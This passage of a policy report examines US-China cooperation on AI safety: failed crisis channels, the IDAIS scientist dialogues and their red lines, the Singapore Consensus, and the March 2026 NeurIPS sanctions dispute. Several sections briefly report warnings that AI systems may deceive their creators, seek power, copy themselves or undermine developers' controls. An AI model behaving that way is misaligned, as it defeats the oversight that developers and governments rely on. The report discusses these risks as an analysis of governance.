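Some Americans also suspect that Beijing uses talks to gain time. In their view, Washington delays new restrictions to avoid spoiling the next meeting, and Chinese developers catch up in the meantime. The former officials in Kimmel's poll doubted that talks on most subjects would make progress, and they had seen enough fruitless talks to take this suspicion seriously.

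The events of 2026 support it only in part. The United States was licensing H200 sales at about the time it agreed to new talks in May. But it made its accusations about distillation just before a meeting in September, and tightened the chip rules just before another in November. If China hoped the talks would hold back such measures, they didn't that autumn. Washington has also caused some of the delay, since it was Trump who resisted new safeguards in September.

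### Channels that failed

Distrust limits what the two sides will discuss, and a political shock can stop the talks entirely. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five kinds of cooperation, including work against drug trafficking and talks on climate. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but high-level military contact did not recover until after they met in California a year later.

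Unpredictable politics halted the climate work until better relations restarted it. This evidence is about official cooperation, and American and Chinese academics could presumably keep writing to each other. But state laboratories and AI safety institutes would have to follow their governments, and they hold much of the knowledge that a joint safety test would need.

Emergency lines have done no better. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. During the balloon incident of February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call because, it said, the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. American officials saw the line as a safety measure that should work even when relations were bad, but the ministry treated answering it as a favour that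 depended on American behaviour.

An AI incident serious enough to need a call would probably also cause a dispute between the two governments. If an American model had just shut down a Chinese port, officials in Beijing might suspect an attack and refuse a call meant to explain that it wasn't one. If a Chinese model were at fault, Beijing would have to make the call, and these two cases provide little evidence of how readily Chinese officials would do so.

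A channel might work better if technicians on both sides used it every week for minor matters, such as newly discovered software flaws. They would know each other's names before an emergency, and they would notice if the other side suddenly went silent. The governments could also agree in advance that neither will close the channel in protest. China could break that promise, but it would give up a service that its own banks and hospitals use.

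### The case for talking anyway

The former American officials who support the talks argue from self-interest rather than trust. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States. According to Chow, she told an audience in San Francisco in July that without dialogue, Americans would cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

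This argument is strong in Washington because it holds even if China never keeps a promise, but in Beijing it would sound like a reason to stay away. If each side believes the other has come to gather intelligence, both have a reason to leave their best engineers at home. Engineers may reveal secrets by answering a technical question too well, while diplomats usually don't know any. Distrust may therefore help explain the absence of technical experts from official talks, which the 2024 interviews treated as a separate barrier.

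If the two sides agreed beforehand on what each may disclose, evaluators could attend the talks without guessing what was safe to say. Singer proposes that the two countries discuss how to organise red-teaming without sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts that their testers use to extract sensitive data. He also wants the US government to work closely with AI developers, so that someone who understands the technology can point out when a seemingly harmless answer would reveal a secret.

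## Dialogues run by scientists

Scientists from the United States, China and Britain have been meeting without waiting for their governments. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023, seven months before the official talks in Geneva, and has held five meetings. Its conveners are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. If official talks achieve little because they lack technical experts, these meetings should have achieved more.

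### From Ditchley Park to London

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Berkeley research centre that helped organise the meeting, lists 19 signatories, four of them at Chinese institutions. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's survival within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to be able to shut down any system that crossed a "red line". They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety.

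The signatories first defined the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Other red lines cover AI systems deceiving their creators, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. BAAI, the Beijing AI academy, co-hosted the meeting, and 13 of the 24 signatories worked in China, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, and the officials "expressed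 enthusiasm".

In Venice that September, the scientists discussed how to enforce the red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) printed their recommendations in full. Developers would have to give their own government a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is very unlikely to cause serious harm. Stricter checks would begin at "early-warning thresholds", capability levels that suggest a model is nearing a red line. An international body would bring national safety authorities together, and new funds would pay for research into ways for one country to verify another's claims about its AI. The scientists repeated the demand for a third of research spending, but now as a target that the funds should "eventually" reach.

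The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 people who signed a warning that some AI systems are already both able and inclined to undermine their developers' controls. The signatories asked for strict testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Afterwards they met Chinese officials and executives again.

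Nobody from BAAI or Zhipu signed in Shanghai, although people from both had signed at the two meetings in 2024. The United States had put both organisations on its Entity List early in 2025, which could explain their absence, but so could the choice of two Shanghai institutions as co-hosts this time.

The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), its main warning was that within a year, people with minimal technical capacity would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that once required a state. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which an AI model would have to be tested and, if necessary, its release delayed, and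 to make this legally binding. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

The dialogues have narrowed considerably since 2023. The Ditchley statement covered risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction in about a page, while the London statement dealt mainly with two kinds of attack and set out detailed priorities for each. This change was probably sensible, since Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* argues that very broad safety dialogues can become incoherent and lead participants to misunderstand one another's concerns. Attacks by criminals and terrorists are also politically easy to discuss, because neither government has to admit that it is the threat.

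### Agreeing in two languages

The scientists write the statements before officials arrive, which makes the drafting less like a negotiation. In Venice, they spent the first half of the event working on the statement and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

Each statement comes in English and Chinese, and the two versions don't always match. The English text of the Ditchley statement called AI safety a "global public good", while the Chinese text called it a common interest (共同利益). In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so private companies supply too little of it. The English term therefore implies a case for public funding, while the Chinese term means only that everyone wants AI safety.

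The Chinese text signed in Venice a year later used the economists' term for "global public good" (全球公共产品). Several Chinese institutions had published a paper that July on AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues identify its lead drafter as Xue Lan, who also signed the Venice text. The vocabularies converged, but the meetings may not have been the reason.

The English and Chinese versions of the London text give different numbers. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original with its official Chinese translation. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. This mistake is easy to make because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands. It does little harm in a closing appeal, but could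 be serious in a rule about which incidents governments must report.

The English and Chinese versions of a footnote define "non-state actors" differently. In English, they include any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, they are actors whom no government has authorised. A private company that hacks on a government's behalf would therefore count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Diplomats drafting a treaty would probably have argued about that footnote for days. The scientists could finish in three days partly because the result is not binding.

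The English text is the original, so the participants probably worked mainly in English. Chinese scientists who don't speak English well would find it hard to contribute, however much they know about AI.

### Advice on running the meetings

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for organisers, published in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting. It focuses on Track 2 meetings that include American and Chinese participants, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Fynn Heide signed the Ditchley statement and now heads the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the IDAIS meetings.

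They took much of their evidence from the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and from a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on the hazards of genetic engineering. They also used handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy, but they admit that these are mainly about ending violent conflicts and that they themselves had little experience of safety dialogues. Their advice is therefore a set of reasonable guesses, but it addresses all five barriers that experts describe.

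| Practice | Reason for it | Barrier it should lower |
|---|---|---|
| Non-partisan funding | People ignore a meeting that seems to favour one country | Distrust |
| Technical subjects | They have clearer right answers than politics, and scientists enjoy them | Distrust; absence of technical experts |
| Unofficial participants | They can explore ideas without committing a government | Unpredictable politics |
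| Repeated contact | People who know each other work together more easily | Distrust; cultural differences |
| Guests from third countries | The meeting looks less like a contest between two powers | Distrust; unpredictable politics |
| Translators and glossaries | Participants can check that they mean the same thing | Language |

The Pugwash conferences damaged their credibility in the United States by taking a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. President Johnson's administration avoided the conferences for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Others thought Pugwash was too anti-communist.

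IDAIS faces a similar problem. Guest and colleagues describe BAAI, its co-host in Beijing, as a quasi-government organisation that receives money from the central and city governments. American critics could object to BAAI's role, and Chinese critics could object just as easily that an American non-profit started the series. Having the two organisations share the hosting is probably as close to neutral as the organisers can get.

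IDAIS has followed some of the guide's other advice only loosely. The guide suggests meeting in relatively neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but four of the five meetings were in Britain, Beijing or Shanghai. The guide also leaves open whether to keep participants' names secret. Secrecy protects people whose colleagues or governments might punish them for attending, but publicity gives the meeting credibility. IDAIS publishes the names of those who sign its statements.

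Some of the advice on running these dialogues may limit what they achieve. Guest and colleagues worry that safety experts could accidentally teach one another how to build more powerful systems, a risk that might lead companies to forbid their staff to attend. They therefore recommend rules against sharing technical specifics and a preference for conceptual discussion. Such rules reassure employers, but they also keep people who could run an experiment together from discussing how to do it. Distrust can thus prevent a dialogue from making much use of its participants' technical knowledge.

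They also recommend telling participants frankly how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise, a scientist who hears a colleague promise caution may feel betrayed if the colleague's company then releases a risky model, even though the colleague had no say in the decision.

### Interest without trust

The American members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue see it as based on mutual interest, not trust between the governments. Hass told Brookings that progress over the seven years had been "very jagged". Some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. An organiser who judged such a dialogue by its latest meeting could easily end it too soon.

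Relying on mutual interest only partly conflicts with the advice to build trust, because Guest and colleagues mean trust between individuals, while Edelman means trust between governments. Informal contact, such as a shared dinner, can build trust between individuals but mostly can't build it between governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue suggests that a group can manage without trust between governments. It is weaker evidence on whether a group could manage without personal trust, since its participants have met for seven years and presumably know one another quite well.

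When Edelman spoke about the dialogue in Geneva, his counterpart was Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. In May 2026 Xiao called a sweeping framework for US-China cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed narrow projects instead, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). These projects included technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and American officials were talking about exchanging test methods. The dialogue may have helped bring this about, but many other people had proposed the same things.

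### What scientists have written together

Three other projects have produced long joint documents, which is closer to ordinary scientific collaboration. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is the most official of them, although Bengio, Clare and Prunkl state that independent experts fully controlled the 2026 edition's content. Chinese experts helped to write the 2025 edition as well as to endorse it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, was on the writing team, and Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel.

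The Singapore Consensus is a list of what AI safety researchers should study next. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary published by the OECD. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026, this time with experts from 13 countries. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects it is being tested, and ways to stop people from retraining open-weight models to do harm.

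The 2026 Singapore Consensus matters here more for its contributors than for its priorities. Its three lead writers come from Harvard in the United States, Cambridge in Britain and Concordia AI in China. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance also contributed. So did people from Britain's AI Security Institute and China's CAICT, although China is outside the international network of such institutes. Singapore's government organised the conference, which may have made it easier for each side to attend.

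The 2026 paper argues that countries can often share safety research with little or no competitive disadvantage, outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. But agreeing on a list of problems is easier than working on one of them, and laboratories in Shanghai and London could both adopt the whole list without ever exchanging a result.

The newest of the three documents shows how a British-Chinese project can leave Americans out. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the international group that produced *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a conference the Chinese government started in 2014. Zeng directs a safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. The contributors include Baidu, Huawei, CAICT, the British Standards Institution and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton,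 but no American university or leading American AI company. Everyone in the writing group came from Chinese institutions or the conference itself, so the British contributors mainly advised.

Qiao and colleagues exclude military uses of AI and rank the remaining risks differently from IDAIS. They consider crime, false information and attacks on critical systems the most pressing, and say the conditions that could lead to a catastrophe are still poorly understood. They assessed how ready 24 countries were for such risks and found particularly large gaps in sharing incident reports and in cross-border exercises. They propose joint arrangements for testing models, verifying promises, responding to incidents, overseeing agents and open models, and helping countries that lack expertise. A British or American evaluator could accept most of this, although the group doesn't name anyone to carry it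 out.

### Has any of this changed what governments or companies do?

According to the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a credible source when making policy. This is weak evidence that the statements influenced policy, because Zhang helped to found the series and gave no example.

The creation of CnAISDA, China's association of AI safety bodies, is evidence that the scientists' dialogues had some influence in China. Four of its backers (Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying) had signed the Venice statement, which endorsed early-warning thresholds, and CnAISDA called for such thresholds in Paris five months later. Singer and colleagues count the Ditchley statement and the Bletchley summit among the international influences on China's debate about AI safety. They also see signs in a speech by President Xi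 that the association's members might be influencing China's leaders.

But the same researchers found in June 2025 that this engagement had not yet led to substantial safety policies inside China, especially rigorous tests of the most advanced models. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's leadership had decided to set up a system for supervising AI safety. Its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior provincial official later wrote in the People's Daily that the goal should include research on keeping general-purpose models under control, which is closer to what the scientists had asked for.

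The *International AI Safety Report* has reached at least some of the people who advise Beijing. AI Safety in China found that CICIR, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited it in an essay published just before the May 2026 summit. The essay argued that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. The citation shows that the report had readers, but not that it changed what any official did.

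Evidence of influence is even harder to find in the United States and Britain. Nobody seems to have traced an American or British rule to an IDAIS statement, and both countries were already setting up safety institutes before the Beijing red lines existed.

Companies appear to have changed least. No leading developer seems to have promised a third of its research budget to safety, which was the clearest demand of 2023. Several signatories of later statements work for AI companies, including Anthropic and the Chinese developer StepFun, but they signed as individuals. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, the companies already had the necessary science but lacked sufficient reason to use it, and another meeting of scientists is unlikely to give them one.

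The meetings therefore only partly support the theory that talks fail because they lack technical experts. With such experts present, the proposals became more specific, and a testing rule with set thresholds is far more useful to an engineer than a promise about "guardrails". However, few of the proposals have gone into effect, and scientists who can explain how to test a model usually can't require a company to provide one.

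### Objections, and what the organisers say

IDAIS's organisers were bringing in new people, including junior researchers, around a stable core, although one complaint is that the same few senior people attend everything. According to IDAIS's lists for the first four meetings, 58 people signed at least one statement, and 30 of them signed only one. Six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, the series' former host. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed before.

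Guest and colleagues defend inviting some of the same people again, though they think the right balance between returning and new participants varies from case to case. New participants create more relationships, but the same people need to meet several times to form strong ones.

The complaint has more force when the projects are considered together. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus's 2026 steering committee have signed an IDAIS statement. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yao and Zhang advise it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, have also signed IDAIS statements. When these documents agree, as they do on testing and on reporting incidents, it is partly because the same people worked on them. If a few of them retired or lost their governments' favour, several channels would weaken at once.

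Chinese participants may also be speaking for the state. Fu Ying was a vice minister, Xue advises China's State Council, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* says the attendance of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting hinted at official backing. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones. They warn that these ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, but don't consider them a reason to exclude anyone. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

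These connections are useful as well. A Chinese scientist with no access to officials could speak more freely but would have nobody to pass the message to. And the statements do not read like government policy. The London one says that delaying release is particularly important for the most advanced open-weight models, because nobody can take them back. That would be inconvenient for the many Chinese developers who release their models in this way. (IDAIS isn't purely unofficial on the other side either. A senior official of Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice.)

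The last common objection is that the statements are not binding. Edelman replied to sceptics of Track 2 that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies", so outside experts can do that work for them. Edelman says such dialogues may produce better ideas than official ones, but does not claim that they have more access.

Guest and colleagues give another reason to publish a statement even if it has no legal force. Each country may hold back from costly safety measures because it assumes the other would never adopt them. That assumption becomes harder to maintain if experts on both sides say publicly that they are worried. This could persuade officials who are unsure about the other side, but probably not those who think its experts say whatever their government wants.

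Gardels compares IDAIS with Pugwash, which first met in 1957 and which he credits with influencing several arms-control treaties. The first, the partial ban on nuclear tests, came six years later. By that standard, it is too early to call IDAIS a failure. But Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, and his comparison is too favorable to IDAIS because the nuclear powers already controlled their own weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

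Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, wants to go beyond statements. In *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, he said that the hardest questions probably need small groups with a narrow subject. He proposed that state laboratories and AI institutes develop a shared vocabulary for risks by testing models together, in groups that might include Singapore, China and Britain. British and Chinese evaluators have already contributed to the same paper in Singapore, so some of the people who could run such a test may have met.

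## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

Most AI researchers meet foreign colleagues at ordinary conferences, not at invitation-only dialogues. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they would refuse papers from institutions under US sanctions. They withdrew the rule four days later and apologised, but by then several Chinese scientific bodies had told their members to stay away.

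### Why safety researchers go to NeurIPS

A non-profit foundation in California runs NeurIPS, which dates from 1987. Researchers submit papers in May, other researchers review them over the summer, and those whose papers are accepted present them in December. Submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, The Wire China reported.

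Much AI safety research is machine learning research. Researchers who find a new way to detect deception in a model want model developers to read about it, and many developers go to NeurIPS. One of the invited speakers in 2026 is Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind, whose subject is how to align AI agents better with human values.

At a poster session, authors stand beside a summary of their work and answer questions from anyone who stops. A doctoral student from Shanghai can question an engineer from OpenAI without an introduction. ChinaTalk's *Reflections from NeurIPS* reported that many of the teams presenting posters at the December 2024 meeting were collaborations between the United States and China. People come to a conference for technical detail, which organisers of safety dialogues often discourage.

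### From 23 to 27 March

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation released its handbook for the 2026 conference. The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US government search tool for checking who was under sanctions.

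The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on Wednesday 25 March by urging all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit nothing to it. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not promptly correct the rule, according to the text carried by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. The Chinese Association of Automation also asked its members to stay away from NeurIPS.

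Individual researchers were refusing too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on Thursday 26 March that she would not review any papers for NeurIPS that year. She had no connection to a listed institution, but told her followers that the policy was "absurd". An AI-generated digest on Caixin's website names two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who turned down senior roles. It adds that Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. (The digest also gets the sanctions lists wrong, so these details need some caution.)

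The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, intervened twice, and press reports disagree on the dates. One intervention was a commentary that accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) dated it to 26 March, but an AFP story in The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), dated it to 27 March.

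The other intervention, CAST's *Statement* (2026), had practical consequences. It is dated 27 March and took effect that day. CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to conferences in China, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It would also no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects.

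Yicai Global (2026) reported these measures at 11:06 that morning. If that was Chinese time, it was still Thursday evening in California. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS announced its reversal on X soon afterwards. All the dated accounts put the reversal on Friday 27 March.

CAST's call for a boycott may not have caused the reversal, which came two days later. Reviewers outside China were already refusing to help, and NeurIPS blamed miscommunication with its lawyers without mentioning pressure. It corrected the rule nearly six weeks before papers were due, so the broad version probably never kept out any papers.

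### Which list?

The search tool belongs to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and covers several lists with different legal effects. The strictest list, of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDNs), bars almost all dealings with those named. Another list covers companies that the US government links to the Chinese military. It bars Americans from investing in these companies, but not from reviewing their papers. By linking to the whole database, NeurIPS treated this investment ban as if it also covered peer review.

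Many people read the rule even more broadly, as covering any institution under any American restriction. The Star's examples included Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, which "various US government agencies" had sanctioned. The Commerce Department's Entity List is separate from OFAC's database.

| Reading of the rule | Chinese institutions it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Any US restriction list | Huawei, SMIC, DJI, China Telecom, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhipu |
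| Everything in OFAC's database | Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and dozens of others |
| The SDN list only | About 873 entities, by Tang's count, but apparently none of those named above |

Press coverage added to the confusion. Yicai Global wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the Entity List, while Tang, writing for the same news organisation, named the SDN list. Caixin's digest placed Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii on the SDN list. That can't be right if the correction readmitted those companies, as The Wire China and Reuters both understood. A researcher in Beijing who read all the coverage could reasonably have concluded that almost any large Chinese institution was at risk.

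The difference between the readings matters a lot for AI safety. People from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu had signed the scientists' 2024 red lines. Huawei had sponsored NeurIPS, according to Reuters, and its staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on safety research. Under the handbook's original wording, NeurIPS would probably have had to refuse a paper by these people.

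The Wire China reported that the ban would also have covered collaborators of listed institutions. Many papers have authors at several institutions, and a single listed one would have been enough to bar a paper. If, for example, 5% of institutions were barred, a paper with authors at four institutions chosen at random would have had about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of including at least one of them. A professor in London would have had to drop a co-author to avoid that risk.

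### What the law requires of a publisher

NeurIPS still bars some authors. In NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation writes that US law forbids it to provide services to SDNs, and that these services include peer review, editing and publishing. It therefore rejects submissions from SDNs and from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with one. It accepts papers from institutions that OFAC lists only as "Non-SDN". (The corrected page still assigns OFAC to the State Department.)

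According to Baptista, NeurIPS had previously barred only SDNs, so the correction restored the old policy. Caixin had reported that the March handbook was the first to tie submissions explicitly to sanctions. Both accounts can be true if earlier organisers applied the restriction without drawing attention to it.

It is less clear that the law forbids ordinary peer review than NeurIPS's wording suggests. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under a trade embargo. According to The Transmitter, journals run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could then continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Substantially rewriting a paper, or co-writing it with a sanctioned party, could still count as a prohibited service, according to Caixin's digest.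 But the 2004 decision was about embargoed countries, and a ban on dealing with a named person may be stricter.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could have disclosed whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. That would have been useful to know, because a conference that had asked for one and failed to get it would be in a much stronger position than one that had only followed its lawyers' advice.

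Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because a foundation may face penalties for publishing a forbidden paper but will rarely end up in court for refusing a lawful one. Such refusals mostly harm the excluded authors. A computer science professor at an American public university, speaking about contact with Chinese colleagues in general, told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, when it restricted Huawei researchers and then backed down after Chinese academics objected.

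The main 2026 conference is in Sydney, but meeting abroad doesn't solve the problem because the foundation is American and must follow American law wherever it holds the conference. Some researchers therefore proposed moving the foundation out of the United States. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the rule's original wording "pointless and self-destructive" and thought relocation was a natural solution. A new host country would have its own sanctions, though they might cover fewer Chinese institutions.

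### After the apology

In an unusually direct apology, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), the NeurIPS foundation accepted responsibility for the error and wrote that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The organising committee, which is made up of researchers, was "particularly saddened" to learn of the error. So there is little reason to think that American scientists had wanted to exclude their Chinese colleagues.

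The Wire China reported in April that CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers, and CAST does not appear to have reversed its measures since. The measures are narrower than the word "boycott" suggests. CAST didn't forbid anyone to submit, and its rule on papers covers only its own projects. It will also still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society evaluates the paper fairly.

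The federation's threat was potentially more serious. Chinese universities use its conference rankings in promotion decisions, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese report on another AI conference. The federation had said it would remove NeurIPS from the rankings if the conference did not correct the rule, but it seems not to have carried out the threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, an undated copy of the rankings, shows NeurIPS 2026 in the top category. This is weak evidence, since the page may be out of date.

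Many Chinese researchers nevertheless hesitated to submit papers. One who had served as an area chair, a senior role in reviewing, told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his collaborators, who worked in different countries and companies, had different constraints.

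Like the foundation's lawyers, these researchers were cautious and gave up more than anyone strictly required. Nobody had banned them from submitting, but they couldn't be sure how a future promotion committee would see it, so staying away was safer. The rule was vague, and so was the warning that the other side issued in response.

Chinese researchers stayed away even after NeurIPS apologised and withdrew the rule, which suggests that the sudden change was not their only concern. The foundation is still subject to American law, and the US government can add a university to the SDN list at any time. Mengye Ren of New York University, NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, said that people and organisations are "at the mercy of international politics and governments". Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the 2026 organising committee, concluded that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny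 to rules formulated by others".

CAST and other national bodies were already acting on that idea. In the two weeks or so after the dispute, they approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making them more competitive, a scientist involved in one of the conferences told The Wire China. Stronger Chinese conferences needn't harm collaboration, and foreigners could attend them. But if Chinese safety researchers send their best work there because NeurIPS seems risky, American and British colleagues will have to look for it there.

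### The December conference

NeurIPS 2026 runs from 6 to 13 December, so nobody can yet compare its attendance with that of earlier years. Nobody seems to have published a count of submissions by country either. NeurIPS (2026) reported in August that it had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and had accepted 102. The dispute evidently didn't shrink the conference overall, but growth elsewhere could hide a fall in Chinese proposals.

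Chinese scientists are still on the programme. Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give the opening invited talk in Sydney. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person to do so at the main site while holding a post at a mainland Chinese university or research institute. A researcher at Peking University is a tutorial chair. These are encouraging signs, but a prominent speaker faces different risks from a junior researcher who needs a promotion.

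IJCAI, a general AI conference that 雷峰网 also covered, offers a rough comparison. It met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. The China Computer Federation had downgraded it from category A to category B, yet Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 concluded that the rankings may influence Chinese researchers less than people assume. However, some authors may have submitted before they heard of the downgrade, and a lower ranking is a much milder signal than a call for a boycott.

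China had the most registered participants in Bremen, 669 people or 26% of the total, but the reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers there than one would expect from that number. Bo An, one of the programme committee's leaders, said this was largely because the consulate in Guangzhou had refused visas to many applicants. Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes Iranians so long. Researchers who go to the Sydney or Paris site do not need an American visa, although they may need an Australian or French one.

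## Rules on research with China, and what happened to joint papers

Most scientific collaboration on AI takes the form of joint papers, which don't need diplomatic approval but may need a grant, a visa or a university's permission. The United States, Britain and China have all tightened their rules on these since 2018. American and Chinese AI researchers were drifting apart long before most of the rules existed, so the rules don't explain every missing joint paper.

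### The Science and Technology Agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement sets general terms for joint work without committing either government to any particular project, and agencies sign their own arrangements under it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) estimates that there are about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety.

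The US-China science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024 while the two countries were still negotiating new terms. They renewed it that December for five years, but only for basic research. The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI and quantum computing among the technologies the renewed agreement excludes. According to *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, it still covers climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality. A State Department official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) earthquake sensor data as an example of what it covers.

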